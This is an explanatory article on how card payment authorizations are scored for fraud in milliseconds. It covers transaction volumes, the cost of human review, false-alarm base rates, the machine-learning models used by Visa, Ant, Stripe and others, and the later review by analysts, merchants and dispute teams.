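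The limit for offline approvals resembles the floor limit of the 1960s, and a thief can similarly spend a little before anyone notices. A chip is harder to copy than an embossed card, but an offline check of the chip won't show that the owner reported the card stolen an hour ago.

The issuer bears more of the risk in an offline approval than in a deferred authorization. Mastercard requires the issuer to accept a chip transaction that the acquirer submits after an offline approval, so the issuer cannot refuse it on the grounds that it was never asked. The issuer can still decline a deferred request, but by then the merchant has already handed over the goods or provided the ride. A transit operator can limit its losses by adding the declined card to a list of cards that its gates refuse, so a thief with a stolen card might get one free ride but should be refused the next time.

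## How many decisions are there, and could people make them?

Visa's networks processed about 281 billion transactions in the year to September 30, 2026, an average of about 8,900 a second. That total combines the first three quarters in Visa's *Operational Performance Data* (2026) with the 74.2 billion transactions that RTTNews' *Visa Q4 Profit Rises* (2026) gives for the fourth. Three years earlier, the yearly total was 212.6 billion, according to Visa, so traffic has grown by about a third.

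Visa also publishes a larger total that counts all transactions on Visa-branded cards, including those carried by other companies' networks. In the 12 months to June 2026, cardholders made 332.4 billion purchases and 15.8 billion cash transactions with these cards, while Visa's own networks processed 274.8 billion transactions. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Visa researchers about a model trained on payment histories, puts the volume at over 300 billion a year, or about 9,500 a second. That figure appears to be the broader count, since Visa's own networks processed only 257.5 billion transactions in the 2025 financial year. For Mastercard, the *Annual Chair Letter* (Janow, 2026) gives more than 175 billion in 2025, or about 5,500 a second.

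None of these totals is an exact count of authorization decisions. Visa's definition covers payments and cash transactions but does not mention declined requests, which also need a decision, so its total may be too low. The totals can also include offline approvals, which involve no decision by the issuer and may make the count too high.

### Average load, peaks and capacity

The Christmas rush hardly shows in quarterly totals. Visa's networks processed about 754 million transactions a day from October to December 2025, only 3 percent more than in the previous three months. The rush is clearer in the figures payment companies publish for particular days and hours.

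Adyen (2025), a payment processor for merchants, reports a peak of 199,000 transactions a minute over the Black Friday weekend, or about 3,300 a second. Its peak may have risen since, as it processed $49 billion over the same weekend a year later, up from $43 billion (Adyen, 2026). Stripe, another processor, reports in *Preparing for peak shopping season 2026* that it handled more than 578 million transactions over the four days. That is an average of about 100,000 a minute, and the busiest minute had 152,000. Marqeta, which processes card payments for issuers, claims a peak of 1,100 a second on Black Friday 2025.

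The load can be fairly even within a busy hour. In New Zealand, Worldline NZ's *Christmas Eve Once Again Takes The 'Busiest Shopping Day Of The Year'* (2025) gives 563,303 transactions for the busiest hour, an average of about 156 a second. The busiest second had 167, or 7 percent more.

The latest public figure for an observed peak across Visa's whole network seems to be from 2013. American Banker's *Visa Preps for a Surge in Traffic* gives 13,236 messages a second during one hour on December 23 of that year. A transaction typically requires two messages, according to *Christmas in July?*, an earlier American Banker article on Visa's annual stress test, so the peak was probably about 6,600 transactions a second. Visa's average today is higher than that.

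The much larger numbers in Visa's publicity describe what the system could handle. In *The heart of Visa*, Taneja (2025) claims a capacity of up to 83,000 messages a second, but also gives a stress-test figure of more than 65,000. Even 83,000 messages would be about 41,500 transactions, a little under five times the current average. Visa (2024) says its fraud software scores 65,000 transactions a second, which may be the same stress-test figure with "messages" changed to "transactions". Treating that figure as the real load would give about 2 trillion purchases a year, seven times too many.

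Visa has reasons to keep so much spare capacity. American Banker reports that its network also serves as a backup when other payment networks fail, and that the company cannot fully predict how much customers will buy. The expense of leaving computers idle for most of the year is tolerable, but employing clerks on the same terms would cost too much.

### How many clerks would it take?

If clerks spent one minute on each decision, roughly 300 billion decisions a year would take 5 billion hours. At 1,800 hours a year each, that would require about 2.8 million full-time clerks. Visa has just over 34,000 employees, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

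The one minute per decision is an assumption, and the number of people needed is proportional to it. At 22 seconds, the average for National Data Corporation's computer-assisted calls around 1970, the work would take about 1 million people. At five minutes, the low end of the estimates for a fully manual authorization in 1968, it would take 14 million. Even at ten seconds, Visa's limit, it would take about 460,000.

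These numbers are enormous but not physically impossible, and the stronger objection is cost. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 5 billion hours would cost $100 billion a year. Taneja claims that Visa's AI systems prevent more than $40 billion of fraud annually. Even if the clerks prevented as much, their wages would be more than twice the value of the fraud they stopped.

A review would cost 33 cents per purchase. The average Visa card purchase is about $46, judging from Visa's totals for the year to June 2026, so that is 0.7 percent of the price. On a $5 coffee it would be nearly 7 percent. The same problem led banks to set floor limits in the 1960s, and it is worse now because people use cards for purchases as small as a coffee.

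The 2.8 million people would be spread across many banks. Visa counts about 14,500 financial institutions on its network and 329 billion transactions a year, an average of about 23 million per institution. The real distribution must be very uneven, and some of the institutions may only serve merchants, so the average illustrates a mid-sized issuer, not a typical one.

If a clerk took a minute to decide on each purchase, this bank would need 213 clerks, of whom about 44 would be busy on average. A bank with a strong enough reason might pay their wages of $7.7 million a year, but every customer would still wait at least a minute at the till, six times as long as Visa allows the issuer.

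Now suppose software approves or declines almost every purchase, and people review only the 0.1 percent with the highest fraud scores. These purchases need a more careful review, so the table below also shows the staff needed at ten minutes per purchase.

| | All purchases, one minute each | Riskiest 0.1%, one minute each | Riskiest 0.1%, ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion purchases a year | 2.8 million people | 2,800 people | 28,000 people |
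| One issuer with 23 million a year | 213 people | 0.2 of a person | 2 people |

Volume is no longer much of an obstacle. The illustrative bank has about 63 risky purchases a day, and a person spending one minute on each could review them all in just over an hour.

Even with few decisions to make, the time limit increases the staff a bank needs, because those purchases can arrive at any hour. To have one clerk ready day and night, the bank must cover 8,760 hours a year, which takes nearly five people working 1,800 hours each. They would spend more than 95 percent of their time waiting for work. If the same purchases could wait until morning, one part-time employee could review them all.

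### Why most alerts are false alarms

The riskiest 0.1 percent of purchases can include genuine ones and leave out some fraudulent ones. Because fraud is rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine purchases than fraudulent ones.

Out of a million purchases, 1,000 are fraudulent. A detector catches 80 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the genuine purchases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
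|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

The detector raises 5,795 alerts, of which 800, about 14 percent, are fraud. An analyst reviewing them would find roughly six genuine purchases for every fraudulent one. The detector wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of genuine purchases, but genuine purchases outnumber frauds 999 to 1, so even that low error rate produces 4,995 false alerts.

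If the detector caught all 1,000 frauds but still flagged 0.5 percent of genuine purchases, the share of alerts that are fraud would rise only from 14 to 17 percent. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half of the alerts to be fraud, the detector could flag no more than about 0.08 percent of genuine purchases, one-sixth as many as before.

The result also depends on how common fraud is. With 100 frauds in the million instead of 1,000, the same detector would raise about 5,080 alerts, and only 80 of them, or 1.6 percent, would be fraud. The analysts would have almost as much work and find a tenth as much fraud.

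This is why it helps to separate card-present from card-not-present payments. Suppose 800,000 of the million purchases take place at a terminal and include 200 frauds, while the other 200,000 are online and include 800. With the same detector, the bank gets 4,159 alerts from terminals, of which 160 (4 percent) are fraud, and 1,636 from online purchases, of which 640 (39 percent) are fraud. An analyst who checked all the online alerts would find four times as much fraud as one who checked all the terminal alerts, with less than half as many alerts to review. A bank could also set a higher threshold at terminals, where the chip has already ruled out many copied cards.

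Fraud rates by count and by value can also differ. If the average fraudulent purchase in the example is $160 and the average genuine one is $80, fraud makes up 0.1 percent of purchases but 0.2 percent of the money. The rate by count is better for estimating how many alerts analysts will face, and the rate by value for estimating how much the bank could lose. A published rate is of little use for either estimate if it isn't labeled as one or the other.

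The networks' publicity contains few rates of either kind. Visa says that in 2025 it blocked nearly twice as many fraudulent online purchases as the year before, an increase of more than 400,000 a day. That implies it blocked somewhat over 800,000 a day, or about 0.09 percent of the 901 million daily transactions on Visa-branded cards. This percentage is not the fraud rate, because it leaves out fraud that Visa missed and fraud in shops, and it compares online fraud with transactions of every kind.

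It is also hard to prove that a blocked purchase was fraudulent, because the payment never happened and nobody can dispute it. Some of the 800,000 may have been false declines. The same doubt applies to Visa's claim, in the brochure for its fraud score, that it prevents $26 billion of fraud a year across 160 billion transactions, or about 16 cents per transaction. Visa does not explain there how it separates prevented fraud from false declines. Visa also says fraud rates in online commerce fell by 8 percent in 2025, but it gives no rate for either year.

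### When the alerts outnumber the analysts

In the example, the detector flags nearly 0.6 percent of purchases, about six times the 0.1 percent in the staffing calculation. The illustrative bank, with 23 million purchases a year, would get about 133,000 alerts, or 365 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 12 full-time people. Finding each fraud would take about 72 minutes, including time spent on false alarms, and cost $24 at the assumed wage. That is reasonable when a thief is about to spend thousands, but it is more than the bank could recover on a $15 purchase.

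If the bank could afford only two analysts, it would have to raise the threshold until about 63 alerts a day remained. The bank has 63 frauds a day in this example, so the analysts could review them all only if the model ranked every fraud above every genuine purchase. With a realistic ranking, some alerts would be for genuine purchases, and the analysts would never see the frauds those alerts displaced. The number of analysts can therefore determine where a bank sets its threshold, however good its model is.

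Peaks make the shortage worse. Suppose the bank usually gets about 365 alerts a day and has enough staff for 400. If purchases rise by half for one day and alerts rise with them, it gets 548 and ends the day with 148 unread. On a normal day the analysts can read only 35 extra alerts, so the backlog takes more than four days to clear. In the meantime, a thief may use a card again before anyone reads the alert about the earlier purchase.

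The size of the peak depends on where customers shop. In Belgium, the payment processor Worldline counted 7 percent more shop payments on Black Friday 2026 than on an average November Friday, according to The Brussels Times' *Black Friday transactions break records again*. In Poland, Adyen's online merchants took 234 percent more revenue that day than on a typical Friday, and its merchants with physical shops took 29 percent more, according to e-biznes.pl's *Black Friday 2026 w Polsce* (2026). The Polish figures suggest that peaks can be much larger online, though they measure revenue, and the number of purchases may have grown less.

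A change in customers' habits could add as many alerts as a rise in the number of purchases. In December, people buy expensive things from shops they have never used and send them to other people's addresses, which can look like fraud. If this doubled the share of genuine purchases that the detector flags, from 0.5 to 1 percent, the bank would get about 680 alerts a day even if the number of purchases stayed the same. The bank could raise the threshold for the season and accept more fraud, or leave it unchanged and let the queue grow. Hiring more analysts helps only if the bank starts early enough to train them before the rush, and they would have little to do afterward.

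## How does a model score a purchase in milliseconds?

A fraud model can score a purchase in milliseconds because the bank does most of the computation before the customer pays. It has already trained the model, summarized the customer's habits and measured how much fraud each merchant attracts. When a request arrives, the software looks up these results, compares the purchase with them and combines the comparisons into a score. Rules that the bank's staff wrote earlier turn the score into an answer.

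### One purchase of $400

Ninety minutes after the customer buys her $80 shoes, someone uses her card number to order a $400 phone from an online electronics shop. The shop uses 3-D Secure, so the issuer receives details of the buyer's browser and can ask the cardholder to confirm the purchase.

The software first fetches the card's profile, a stored summary of how the customer normally uses it. In this example, the profile holds her average purchase (about $50), her usual number of purchases per day (two), and the time and place of her latest purchase. A real profile can contain many more figures.

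The bank can update the customer's profile after each purchase without rereading her whole history. For example, it can take 98 percent of the old average and add 2 percent of the new amount. If her average was $50 before she bought the shoes, it became 0.98 × $50 + 0.02 × $80, or $50.60. Older purchases count for less over time, so the average follows her habits as they change.

The software then computes features, which are numbers that describe the new purchase, often by comparing it with the profile. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, as in the table below, which uses invented numbers.

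| Feature | Value for the phone order | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −6.9 |
| Amount against habit | 8 times her average, or 3 doublings | 0.8 per doubling | +2.4 |
| Recent frequency | 5 requests today, 3 more than usual | 0.3 per extra request | +0.9 |
| Distance | 300 miles from the shoe shop after 90 minutes | 1.5 if the trip needs more than 100 miles an hour | +1.5 |
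| Merchant risk | 4 times the average fraud rate, or 2 doublings | 0.5 per doubling | +1.0 |
| Total | | | −1.1 |

This kind of model, called a logistic regression, converts the total into a probability of fraud with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), which gives 25 percent for a total of −1.1. The starting value alone would give 0.1 percent, the share of fraud among all purchases in the earlier example. The shoes cost slightly more than the customer's average purchase and were otherwise normal, so the model gives them 0.17 percent.

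The bank may convert the probability into a score on a more convenient scale, such as the earlier one of 0 to 100. The phone order might score 84, because its 25 percent chance of fraud is far above the overall rate of 1 purchase in 1,000.

The issuer then applies its rules to the score. It declines any purchase that scores above 90 and asks the cardholder to confirm an online purchase that scores between 70 and 90. This purchase falls in the second range, so the issuer sends a code to the cardholder's phone. If she placed the order herself, perhaps from work on a network that made her browser appear to be in another city, she enters the code and the issuer approves the purchase. A thief who has only her card number cannot enter the code, so the order fails.

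Rules can also override the score. A purchase on a closed account fails even if its fraud score is low. If staff learn in the morning that thieves are testing stolen card numbers at a particular online shop, they can write a rule against small purchases there by noon. Retraining the model would take longer, partly because retraining requires examples the bank already knows are fraudulent.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system with the same stages at Ant International, a payment company that serves merchants in Asia and elsewhere. One platform gathers the data, a model computes the score, and another platform combines the score with the active rules. The company also sets an intervention budget, a limit on the share of payments the system may interfere with. In its recent tests, the limit was 0.5 percent.

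### What has to wait for the request

The software can calculate the customer's average in advance, but it can compare the $400 with that average only after it receives the purchase amount. The rest of the example also divides into work done in advance and work done once the purchase details arrive.

| Part of the decision | Before the request | After the request arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Update the customer's average | Divide the new amount by the average |
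| Frequency | Count her earlier requests that day | Add the new request and compare the total with her usual number |
| Distance | Record the time and place of her last purchase | Compute the distance and the speed |
| Merchant risk | Compute the shop's past fraud rate | Look it up |
| Score | Train the model to find the weights | Multiply, add and convert |
| Answer | Write and test the rules | Apply them |

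Anything the bank prepares in advance can go out of date. A shop's fraud rate usually changes slowly, so last night's figure is good enough, but a count of recent requests has to be current. If the bank updated that count only at night, a thief could make 20 purchases in an hour and each would look like the first of the day.

Fetching the data can take as long as computing the score. At Ant, retrieving the payment histories of the user, the card and the device typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, according to Han and colleagues. The model then runs on a GPU, a processor that performs many calculations at once, and takes 47 milliseconds on average and 80 at the 99th percentile. The whole process must finish within 250 milliseconds. The timings are the company's own measurements.

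Ant's model has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the logistic regression in the example has five. Ant's model can still score a purchase in time, partly because it uses only about 1.7 billion of its parameters for each score.

### Five kinds of model

More complicated models can use more of the customer's history, or other people's, but most of them also cost more to run.

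| Model | Data it uses | Work when the request arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Features of the purchase | One multiplication per feature |
| Boosted trees | The same features, in combination | A few thousand comparisons |
| Recurrent network | The card's purchases in order | One update of a stored summary |
| Transformer | The card's purchases, compared with one another | More for a longer history |
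| Graph network | Links between cards, devices and merchants | Fetching and combining data on everything linked to the purchase |

A logistic regression is easy to explain, since the table for the phone order shows what raised the score. Its weakness is that it treats each feature separately. Spending $400 is normal in an electronics shop and strange in a coffee shop, but the model adds the same 2.4 in both cases unless someone creates a feature for the combination.

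Boosted trees can find such combinations themselves. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is more than five times the average and, if so, whether the merchant is a coffee shop. Training builds many small trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. A model with 500 trees and six questions in each makes 3,000 comparisons per purchase, which takes a computer very little time. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025), citing Visa, describes Visa's scoring system as a combination of boosted trees and neural networks.

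Both kinds of model can use only the parts of a customer's history that the features capture. Suppose two cards have the same average purchase amount and the same number of purchases today. One was used for groceries, gas and lunch. The other was used for several tiny purchases a minute apart, which is how a thief might test whether a stolen card works. If no feature measures the order and spacing of the purchases, the model cannot distinguish the two patterns.

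A recurrent network processes a card's purchases one by one, updating a list of numbers that summarizes them. The bank can store this list, so a new purchase requires only one more update, whether the card's history contains 10 purchases or 10,000. But the whole history has to fit into the same short list, so details of older purchases tend to be lost.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, compares each purchase directly with the earlier ones, so it can use a purchase from eight months ago as easily as one from yesterday. However, doubling the length of the history roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. If the model compares every purchase with itself and all earlier ones, a history of 256 purchases requires about 33,000 comparisons and a history of 512 about 131,000. A bank could store the results for old purchases and compare only the new one with the rest, but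 it would have to store and fetch much more data for every card.

None of these models can detect a connection between different customers unless a feature describes it. For example, if someone uses ten people's cards on the same phone within a day, each card may have an ordinary history. A graph network can detect the pattern because it combines data on each card or account with data on others linked to it, such as by a shared device or address.

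Han and colleagues give an example of a buyer who kept changing cards. After the first refusal, the buyer switched to another card but kept the device and internet address. After the second, the buyer changed both the card and the device but kept the address. The third attempt succeeded, two minutes after the first. A model that used only each card's own history would have registered a single attempt on each.

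### How BRIGHT prepared the links in advance

Graph networks are difficult to use during a payment because the number of links grows quickly with each step away from an account. If every account has 50 links, an account can have up to 2,500 others two steps away. A popular merchant may be linked to millions of cards. Fetching all that data while the customer waits could take much longer than computing the score.

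In *Graph Neural Networks in Real-Time Fraud Detection with Lambda Architecture* (2021), Lu, Han and colleagues proposed splitting the network into two parts for use in online marketplaces, an approach they developed further in *BRIGHT* (2022). The first part runs in batches and summarizes the links from past purchases as lists of numbers, called embeddings. The second part runs at checkout and computes a score from the stored embeddings and the details of the new purchase, so it does not have to work through the whole graph again.

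In their tests, *BRIGHT* reduced the time needed to compute a score by a factor of 7.8 on average. Sultana, Maheen and colleagues (2025), in *detectGNN*, cite the work as cutting latency at the 99th percentile, a measure of the slowest cases, by more than 75 percent. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fraudulent purchases above genuine ones, was 2 percent higher than for the comparison models.

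*BRIGHT* also prevents the model from learning from the future by passing information between linked purchases only from earlier ones to later ones. Suppose a customer bought something in March, and in April a thief used the same device. If the training data linked the two purchases and information could pass in both directions, the model could use the April fraud to judge the March purchase. It would look very accurate in training but do worse in real use, where later purchases haven't happened yet.

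Embeddings computed in advance do not include the newest links. If a thief starts using ten stolen cards on one phone this morning, embeddings from last night will not connect them. The bank can partly make up for this with a simple feature, such as the number of cards used on the same device in the past hour.

Four years later, Ant divides the work in much the same way. Its software computes the graph embeddings offline and looks them up during a payment, but it runs the parts of the model that process the payment history and the features live.

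### Learning from purchases without fraud labels

Ordinary fraud models learn from purchases that a bank has labeled as fraudulent or genuine. Fraud is rare, and the labels often arrive late. A transaction foundation model first learns a task that needs no such labels, such as predicting a customer's next purchase. The bank can check each prediction against the purchase that followed, so it can use every payment history for training. It can then adapt the model to detect fraud and do other tasks.

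The method comes from language models, which learn by predicting the next token, usually a word or part of a word. It was not obvious that this would work for payments. The Stack quotes Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, as saying that payments, like language, have structure and an order in time, but have fewer distinct tokens and little that corresponds to grammar.

Visa's TREASURE is a transformer that predicts the next purchase on a card. Yeh and colleagues used about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders, recorded between September 2020 and November 2022, and set the last month aside for testing. The model handles fixed details, such as the issuing bank, separately from details that change with each purchase, so it processes the fixed ones only once. It also predicts the outcome of the current purchase, such as whether it will be approved. Training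 gives the most weight to predicting whether the purchase is abnormal for that cardholder.

Predicting the next merchant is hard because Visa has more than 150 million of them. Comparing them all at every step would take too much memory, so during training the model learns to tell the right merchant from about 1,000 wrong ones chosen at random. In the test, its first guess was correct about 14 percent of the time.

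TREASURE scored 2.12 times as high at detecting abnormal purchases as the system Visa was using. Visa keeps the metric secret, so this does not necessarily mean that TREASURE finds 2.12 times as much fraud. If the metric is a percentage capped at 100, the old system scored at most about 47.

Learning several tasks at once seems to account for less than half of the improvement. A version that Yeh and colleagues trained only to detect abnormal purchases scored 1.96 times as high as the old system. The type of network made a bigger difference. When they replaced the transformer with either of two common recurrent networks, the ratio fell to 1.44 or 1.40. The balance between tasks mattered even more. A version that gave all of them equal weight scored only 0.18 times as high as the old system.

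When the paper appeared, the researchers had tested TREASURE only offline, on stored transactions, and were still working toward deployment. They limit each history to the last 512 purchases, which covers more than two years for most cardholders and limits the computation for each score. They call the latency feasible for real-time processing but give no figure.

### Visa's second model still needs features

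*TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa's researchers, combines payment histories with about 400 features designed to detect anomalies. It uses three transformers in a row. The first processes the features, the second adds basic details such as the amount, time and merchant, and the third compares the purchase with earlier ones. Passing on every feature separately would take too much computation, so a layer condenses the first transformer's results into a few summaries.

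The best version detected anomalous transactions 22.5 percent better than Visa's production model, again on an undisclosed metric. A version that used the features of a single purchase and no payment history scored only 7.7 percent better, so the history helped. But it could not replace the features, since two versions that used only the history scored 87 and 90.5 percent worse than the production model.

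However, the histories in this test were only eight purchases long, and the features may already have summarized much of what happened before. A longer history might have been more useful on its own. But detection improved slightly when the researchers limited how far back the model could compare purchases, and they suggest that the task may not depend much on the distant past.

These results also come from stored transactions, so they do not show how the model would perform on live payments. The best design takes about 2.5 times as long per score as a simpler one with three transformers. *TransactionGPT* reports that this design still meets the company's time limit but does not state the limit.

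### Why not use a general language model?

A bank could also describe a customer's purchases in plain English and ask a general language model to interpret them. The Visa researchers tried something similar. They trained several language models to use written descriptions of past purchases to predict which of about 800 categories the next merchant would belong to, then compared these models with a version of their own.

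Llama2-7B, the most accurate language model tested, has 7 billion parameters and took 84.9 milliseconds per prediction. *TransactionGPT* has 56 million parameters, less than 1 percent as many, and took 0.27 milliseconds on the same type of GPU. It was also slightly more accurate.

The difference comes partly from writing purchases as text. "The customer spent $80 at a shoe shop on Tuesday at noon" contains more than a dozen tokens, and a language model must process each with billions of parameters. A specialized model can condense the purchase into a single item before comparing it with others. Much of what a language model has learned, such as how to write a letter, is also useless for this task, because payment records consist mostly of numbers and codes.

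At 84.9 milliseconds, a language model would still easily meet Visa's ten-second deadline, but volume is a greater problem. At Visa's average of 8,900 transactions a second, Llama2-7B would need about 760 GPUs and the specialized model three. Both would need more at peak times. A bank with 23 million purchases a year receives less than one a second on average, so it could run the language model on one GPU for much of the day. However, the language model would be no more accurate than the specialized one if the results for merchant categories also held for fraud.

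That is uncertain, because the test did not involve fraud. Llama2-7B also dates from 2023, and newer models and processors may narrow the gap. A bank that wanted a written explanation of each decision would wait even longer, since a language model produces text one token at a time.

Language models can still help before a customer pays. The best version of *TransactionGPT* used one to turn written descriptions of merchant categories into embeddings, which gave it a better starting point for training. This increased its advantage over the production model from 19.2 to 22.5 percent, and the language model did not have to run during each payment.

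### Revolut, JPMorgan and Mastercard

Revolut, a financial technology company, has trained the PRAGMA family of models on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. The models range from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, according to *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026). They learn by filling in hidden parts of the records rather than by predicting the next purchase. Revolut adapts them to fraud detection, credit scoring and other tasks.

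*Closing the context gap is what banking AI needs*, an article by the consultancy Thoughtworks, credits PRAGMA with a 64.7 percent improvement in recall for external fraud. Recall is the share of all fraud that a model finds. If the old model found 40 percent, the new one would find about 66 percent. The article does not give the old model's recall or specify whether the result comes from live payments.

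JPMorgan's model covers card payments, wire transfers and ACH payments, which are transfers between U.S. bank accounts. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026), the bank trained it on up to 400 billion tokens. A transaction can take up several tokens, so the training data may contain far fewer transactions than tokens. The model improved card fraud detection by up to 85.5 percent and ACH fraud detection by 27.4 percent compared with models the bank had built for each task.

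The headline probably overstates this result. "Up to" suggests that 85.5 percent was the best of several figures, and the model catches 85 percent more fraud only if the improved detection metric is recall. It is also unclear whether the model has run on live payments.

Mastercard is developing what it calls a large tabular model, which learns from tables instead of text. Mastercard says it is training the latest version on billions of anonymized transactions and plans to use hundreds of billions. The data include fraud, chargebacks and loyalty programs, according to PYMNTS's *Banks and FinTechs Are Sitting on the Most Powerful AI Dataset*. The company claims "strong results", but there seem to be no published figures to support this. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Expands Gen AI Push With Model Built for Payments* described the model as still in development when Mastercard announced it in March 2026,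 so Mastercard had probably not yet used it to decide live payments.

### Results from live payments

Stripe and Ant have reported results that appear to come from live payments. Both companies mainly serve merchants, so their models can screen a purchase separately from the card issuer's own system, and the results may not apply to banks.

Stripe trained its model on tens of billions of transactions and claims that it increased the detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses from 59 to 97 percent. In these attacks, thieves try large numbers of stolen card numbers to find the ones that still work. The Stack quotes the company as saying that the improvement happened "overnight", which suggests that the model was already running on live payments. The detection figures cover only one type of fraud, and card testing may be easier to recognize than a single purchase with a stolen card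 because it involves so many attempts.

Ant's evidence is stronger because the company ran a randomized experiment. From June 8 to October 14, 2026, it assigned payments to the new model, periodically retrained boosted trees, or an older neural network. All three had the same rules and 0.5 percent intervention budget.

In the first stage, until August 2, the models scored card payments without affecting them. Ant later checked what share of the payments confirmed as risky each model had placed in its highest-scoring 0.5 percent. The share was 29.8 percent for the new model, 16.5 percent for the older network and 7.4 percent for the boosted trees. At that cutoff, the new model would still have missed about 70 percent of the risky payments.

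In the second stage, the models' scores affected real decisions. The share of card spending lost to chargebacks was 28 percent lower with the new model than with the boosted trees, or 26 percent lower after adjusting for payment dates. The company's headline figure, a 37.9 percent reduction in the overall loss rate, combines results from several payment businesses. The second-stage figure is probably a better guide to the model's effect on card payments because it covers only the period when the model could prevent losses.

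The company ran and reported the test itself. It counted only losses recorded by October 25, 11 days after the experiment ended, so some chargebacks were probably still to come. Random assignment makes it likely that these will affect all three groups similarly, but a model that stopped quickly reported fraud better than slowly reported fraud would look better than it was.

Han and colleagues also tested the model on a large set of simulated card payments, where it ranked 83 percent of the fraud among the riskiest 0.5 percent of payments. That is nearly three times the share it found on live payments, so a good result on simulated data is weak evidence of how well a model will work in practice.

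To find out which data mattered, the researchers removed one kind at a time and measured recall at the same 0.5 percent limit on a sample of stored payments. The full model found 10.1 percent of the risky payments. It found 5.5 percent without the links between users, 4.4 percent without the features, and 1.8 percent without the payment histories. With the features alone, it found 0.3 percent.

This is almost the opposite of Visa's result, in which features alone beat the production model and histories alone did very badly. The two companies used different data, and Visa's features may have contained more information about past purchases than Ant's. So neither test shows that banks in general should rely on features or on histories.

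Training without labels helped most where Ant had few examples of fraud. AlipayHK, its business in Hong Kong, had only 732 risky payments in the training data. After training on unlabeled histories and a tenth of the labels, the model found 27.8 percent of the risky payments within the 0.5 percent limit. The same model trained on all the labels, but without the unlabeled histories, found 10.4 percent. A small bank with few fraud cases might benefit in the same way if it had access to a model that a larger company had trained.

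## What do human analysts do once the machine has decided?

After software has approved or declined a purchase, bank analysts may review the alert, an online merchant's staff may check the order before it ships, and dispute teams may argue over the money months later. They have minutes to weeks for each case, while the issuer's software had at most ten seconds.

The $400 phone order could reach all of them. Suppose this time the shop does not use 3-D Secure. The issuer receives no details of the buyer's browser and cannot tell that the order came from 300 miles away, so its estimate of the chance of fraud falls from 25 percent to about 7 percent. The score might drop from 84 to 75, which is still high enough for an extra check, but the issuer cannot request one at the checkout. It approves the order and creates an alert.

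### An alert at the bank

The analyst who opens the alert typically sees the score, the card's recent purchases and the customer's contact details. The record shows five requests in one day, including a pair of shoes bought in person 90 minutes before the phone. This looks odd but doesn't prove fraud, so the next step is usually to ask the cardholder by text message, app or phone call. Software often sends the first message, and analysts handle the cases in which the customer denies the purchase or does not reply.

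If the customer says she did not order a phone, the analyst blocks the card, sends a new one and opens a claim. If she did order it, the analyst closes the alert. The decision is harder when she doesn't reply, because the analyst must either leave the card open to a possible thief or block it, perhaps while she is standing at a till.

The phone order stays approved, so the analyst can only prevent later purchases. If a thief is spending $400 an hour, every hour of delay in reviewing the alert costs another $400.

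An analyst also cannot approve a purchase after the software has declined it, because the merchant has already received the decline. The analyst can lift a block so that a second attempt succeeds, but the customer has to make it.

Banks rarely publish how many alerts their analysts read or how long each one takes, so the ten minutes in the earlier staffing example is an assumption. A case that needs three phone calls would take much longer than one the customer settles with a text.

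### The parcel that has not left yet

The shop's analyst has more power over the phone order than the bank's analyst, because the shop can cancel the sale and reverse the authorization until the parcel leaves.

This analyst sees different evidence. The bank knows how the customer uses her card everywhere, while the shop knows what she ordered, where to send it, which device placed the order and what she has bought there before. A new account, an expensive phone and a delivery address in another state would be reasons to call the buyer. However, a thief who put their own number on the order can answer that call.

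The shop cannot review an order indefinitely, because Visa's rules make an approval valid only for a set period and an honest customer is waiting for her phone. Once a courier has the parcel, the shop can at best try to recall it. Sellers of gift cards or game credits have no parcel to hold back, and their customers expect the product at once, so any review delays them.

In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), merchants said they manually screened an average of 21 percent of their online orders, down from 25 percent in 2024. They declined 18 percent of the orders they screened. At those rates, a shop with 1,000 orders a day would review 210, decline 38 and approve the other 172 after a delay. If each review took five minutes, the reviews would take 17.5 hours of work a day.

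The figures come from a survey of 1,278 merchant professionals in 37 countries. The Merchant Risk Council (2026), a trade association, released it in March. Two Visa businesses that sell fraud and dispute tools, Visa Acceptance Solutions and Verifi, co-sponsored it. The research firm B2B International collected the answers in November and December 2025.

The 21 percent appears to be an average across merchants, so a small shop may count as much as a large one. People probably review a much smaller share of all online orders, because large merchants rely more on software. The council's members, most of them large, used software to screen 83 percent of orders, compared with 52 percent for other large merchants. They also screened fewer orders by hand. The organizers added more merchants from Europe and Latin America this year, which may explain part of the fall from 25 to 21 percent.

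Some of the merchants' estimates look too high. On average, they estimated that 3.5 percent of accepted orders turned out to be fraudulent. Visa now treats a ratio of 1.5 percent as excessive in most regions, even though that ratio includes disputes as well as fraud.

The same merchants are trying to spend less on this work. The share whose top priority in fraud management was minimizing operating costs rose from 10 percent in 2024 to 29 percent. Slightly over half of senior fraud staff expected spending on people to stay flat or fall over the next two years. Yet 52 percent of fraud professionals said the work had taken more of their time in the past year, while 13 percent said less.

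### A claim for $400

Suppose the shop's analyst releases the order. Three weeks later the customer finds the charge on her statement and tells her bank that she never bought a phone. Most people seem to go straight to their bank with such complaints. Visa's *Dispute Resolution*, an undated description of its services, gives the share as 76 percent.

In the United States, the bank's duties to her depend on the card. Regulation E covers debit cards and Regulation Z covers credit cards.

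| | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer reports the error | Within 60 days after the bank sends the statement | Within 60 days after the bank sends the statement, in writing |
| Bank's first deadline | Finish the investigation in 10 business days or provide provisional credit | Acknowledge the claim within 30 days |
| Bank's final deadline | 45 days, or 90 for a debit card purchase | Two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days |
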